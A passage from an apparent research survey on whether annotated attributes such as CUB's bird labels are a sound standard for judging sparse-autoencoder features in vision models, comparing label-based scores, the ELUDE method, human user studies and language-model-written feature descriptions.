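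The source of the match matters when the mix of birds changes. In a new collection with 120 sparrows, only 20 of which have striped wings, and 80 other birds with striped wings, the sparrow feature's precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.17 and its recall from 0.80 to 0.20. The source also matters when someone wants to change the model. Switching off the sparrow feature to make a classifier ignore wing stripes would remove information about sparrows and might leave the information about stripes in place.

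## Whether annotated attributes are the right standard

Every score and check described so far, including the perturbation test, starts from an attribute that somebody chose to annotate. A feature that responds clearly to something nobody annotated, such as bird feeders, can't score well. How much this matters depends on what the list of attributes leaves out.

### Why researchers use them

Klotz and colleagues use annotated attributes as a substitute for human judgment. Many researchers consider user studies the best test of interpretability, and the labels already record what people noticed in the images.

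Labels also cost nothing to reuse, whereas every new SAE needs a new user study. For *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) paid about 440 people $2.95 each, roughly $1,300 in total, to test features from six vision models. At that rate per model, testing the 500 or more SAEs that Karvonen's team trained for a single board game would cost over $100,000.

With labels, every set of features is tested on the same images and the same questions, which user studies don't guarantee. In an older kind of test, people see images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, so participants should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for one model, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another,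 ViT-B/32, apparently because the weakly activating images helped them rule out the wrong answer. In the original test, the scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting these baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead by about three points. Dividing each difference by the gap between the baseline and 100% makes the models almost equal, at 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ViT-B/32.

Measures that need neither labels nor people aren't an obvious replacement for annotated attributes. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compares seven of them on 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative.

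### What a fixed list leaves out

Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that Network Dissection is limited by the labelled images it uses. A unit can respond to something people would easily recognise and still get a low score because Broden, their collection of images, has no label for it. Zhou and colleagues repeated the warning in the longer account of the method.

This is one reason workers rejected most of the automatic labels in AlexNet's first layer. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units there. In a later layer, their method labelled a unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

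The mix of concepts can also favour some models over others. Broden has 584 object classes but only 47 textures and 11 colours, so a layer can have at most 47 unique texture detectors. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors, so they might have compared better on a list with more textures.

The gap is much larger when researchers use CUB to judge a general model. Even if each of the 312 attributes had its own perfect feature in the CLIP dictionary of 24,576 features, those features would make up only 1.3% of the dictionary. The rest could respond to dogs, printed text or nothing in particular, and researchers couldn't distinguish these cases using CUB's attributes.

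CUB's list of attributes is incomplete even for photographs of birds. In the user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, most participants recognised that one SAE feature responded to branches and another to water, but CUB has no attribute for either. A search for the attribute that best matches the water feature might return "duck-like shape", which would be worse than finding no match.

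The granularity of the attribute list also affects the scores. Klotz and colleagues got notably higher matching scores on COCO than on CUB, which they attribute to COCO's smaller set of broad, distinct categories. They acknowledge that the quality and granularity of the labels limit their matching score. Their perturbation score has the same limit, because it tests only features that the matching selected.

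### Treating the list as a partial reference

Rocchi and colleagues, who introduced concept cones, treat annotated concepts as only a partial reference. They expect that a small subset of the SAE features can recover the concepts that should be there, but they don't expect every feature to match a concept. They argue that such a reference is necessary because many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, so reconstruction can't show which one is meaningful. They also accept that the reference reflects human choices and biases.

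This is a good reason to search the score matrix for each attribute's best feature and not to penalise features that match nothing. But passing the test gives little evidence about the dictionary's other features.

An SAE's failure to match the annotated attributes is more informative than a match, provided that a linear probe can find those attributes in the model's activations. But an SAE with limited capacity might lack a feature for the colour of a bird's throat simply because its training images rarely showed birds. The reference attributes should therefore be common in the SAE's training data.

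### Splitting a model into labelled and unlabelled parts

Another response is to measure how much the list misses. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, tried to reproduce a classifier's predictions from attribute labels and then counted how many extra features they needed. They gave each class a score from the sum

$$W_A^{\top}A(x) + V^{\top}U f(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is the list of attribute labels for image $x$ and $f(x)$ is the model's own features. The matrix $U$ reduces these features to a small number $r$ of new ones, and $W_A$ and $V$ hold the weights. The team first fitted $W_A$ by itself, with an L1 penalty to keep the number of attributes small. They fitted $U$ and $V$ only afterwards, since the model's features could otherwise have done all the work. A prediction counts as explained if the sum gives the same class as the model.

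| Model | Explained by attributes alone | With added features |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor scene | 95.7% | Not needed |
| 16 kinds of scene | 46.2% | Over 75% with 8 |
| Concept bottleneck model on CUB | 29.4% | Over 80% with 8 |
| ResNet18 on CUB | 26.6% | Close to its upper limit with 32 |

A list of attributes can be adequate for one question about a model and poor for another. The first two rows use the same 112 objects and parts. Six of them, including sky, floor and tree, were enough to separate indoor from outdoor scenes, but the full list explained less than half of the predictions for 16 kinds of scene. Even all of the model's features could explain only 78% of those predictions, because the explanation used different images from the ones the model had learned from.

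Some of the added features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to castle-like buildings. On CUB, one of four added features responded most strongly to roadrunners, a species that had never been identified correctly from the attributes alone.

However, the low figures for CUB may overstate how much the attributes miss. Majority-voted labels are enough to identify a bird's species, so they should have explained most of the predictions. If Ramaswamy and colleagues used the original image labels, as seems likely from the low figures, the added features may partly be compensating for annotators' mistakes. The added features were also trained to reproduce the model's predictions, so we can't infer from their number how many of an SAE's features lack a label.

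### Testing features on people

Colin and colleagues tested whether people understand a feature, without using a list of annotated attributes. They trained TopK SAEs on six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B had been trained to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained for general use. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone.

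To choose comparable features, the team took one image from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes and found the three features that mattered most to a classifier's prediction for that image. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image made to activate it. They then did one of two tasks.

In the first task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. The score, called *localizability*, is 0.5 for a click on a pixel with the average heatmap value and 1 for a click on the highest value. If the average lies at the 70th percentile of the pixels, a click at the 90th percentile is two thirds of the way from the average to the top, so it scores 0.83. The team describes 0.5 as chance, but a random click in this example would score only 0.40 on average. Chance is usually even lower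 for features that fire in a small area.

In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team measured *plausibility* by using CLIP to compare each description with the parts of the nine photographs where the feature fired most strongly; the chance level was 0.19. They measured *agreement* as the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

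| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement. People may therefore misunderstand a feature that seems clear to them.

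Selecting features by their importance for ImageNet classification may have helped the supervised models, because a model trained to predict named classes is likely to have features for things that people name. CLIP scored below both supervised models even though using it as a judge could have favoured it, and the results were similar with six other judges.

### What predicted people's understanding

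Of the model properties Colin and colleagues examined, *locality* best predicted these scores. It measures how concentrated a feature's activity is in one part of an image. Its rank correlation was 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The first two scores use the same heatmaps as locality, which may inflate their correlations. Agreement is better evidence because it compares only the descriptions. Concentrated features would score lower by chance, so differences in chance level can't explain the result.

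Models also scored higher if they grouped things into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. On one dataset of such judgments, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.85, but on another they were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreeing with people about finer similarities, such as those between butterfly species, didn't predict the scores, and neither did attending to the same image regions as people.

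Performance at classifying images, segmenting them or grouping the parts of an object didn't significantly predict the scores either. The team concludes that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to show this. Segmentation performance had a correlation of −0.77 with plausibility, which isn't significant (p = 0.072) but is nearly as strong as some of the significant correlations. In the May 2026 version of the paper, Colin and colleagues wrote that locality and broad alignment with people can close the gap between foundation and supervised models. They have since changed "can" to "might", which fits the evidence better.

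### Comparing the two standards

No published study appears to have compared label-based scores with human results of this kind on the same features. Colin and colleagues object that Network Dissection equates interpretability with alignment to concepts. They cite their results on human similarity judgments as evidence, but never scored their features against annotated attributes.

Two older studies come closest to testing whether units that match human labels better are also easier to understand. In the test by Bau and colleagues, workers judged whether a label fitted a unit, which doesn't show whether units with a higher IoU are easier to understand. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, scored AlexNet's units against ImageNet's class labels and also asked people to interpret synthetic images that activated the units. The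 measures gave different estimates of how selective the units were. But this study covers neurons and object classes, so it doesn't show whether people would understand an SAE feature with a high F1 for "striped wing".

If someone also scored the features that Colin's team tested, using annotated images, the features that people understood well but that matched no attribute could show how much the attribute list misses. This would take more responses, because the team spread its trials over many features and collected only about one to three clicks for each.

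### Machine-written descriptions

A language model can describe a feature without being limited to a fixed list of attributes. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, one model writes a caption for each of 16 squares in an image. A second model reads the captions alongside the feature's values, describes what the feature responds to, and uses this description to predict the values on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

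For the same SAE, the average score ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on which language model was used. A low score can therefore come from a poor caption or a weak language model as well as from an unclear feature. The model's scores correlated with those of human participants (r = 0.62), but the comparison covered only two features and 14 images, and the correlation's 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

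The evidence for language models as judges of text is somewhat better. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the test on 30 features of a language model, and the machine judge's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, although the correlation between their scores was lower, at 0.74. But even a reliable judge can't compensate for a bad description. Kopf and colleagues tested descriptions of 50 neurons in ResNet50 and found an average AUROC of 0.95 for the CLIP-Dissect method and 0.44 for MILAN. Anyone who had used only MILAN might have concluded that the neurons had no clear meaning.

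Machine-written descriptions could also help extend an annotated list. Researchers could generate descriptions for the features that match no attribute, have people label a sample of images for the most promising descriptions, and score the features against the new labels.
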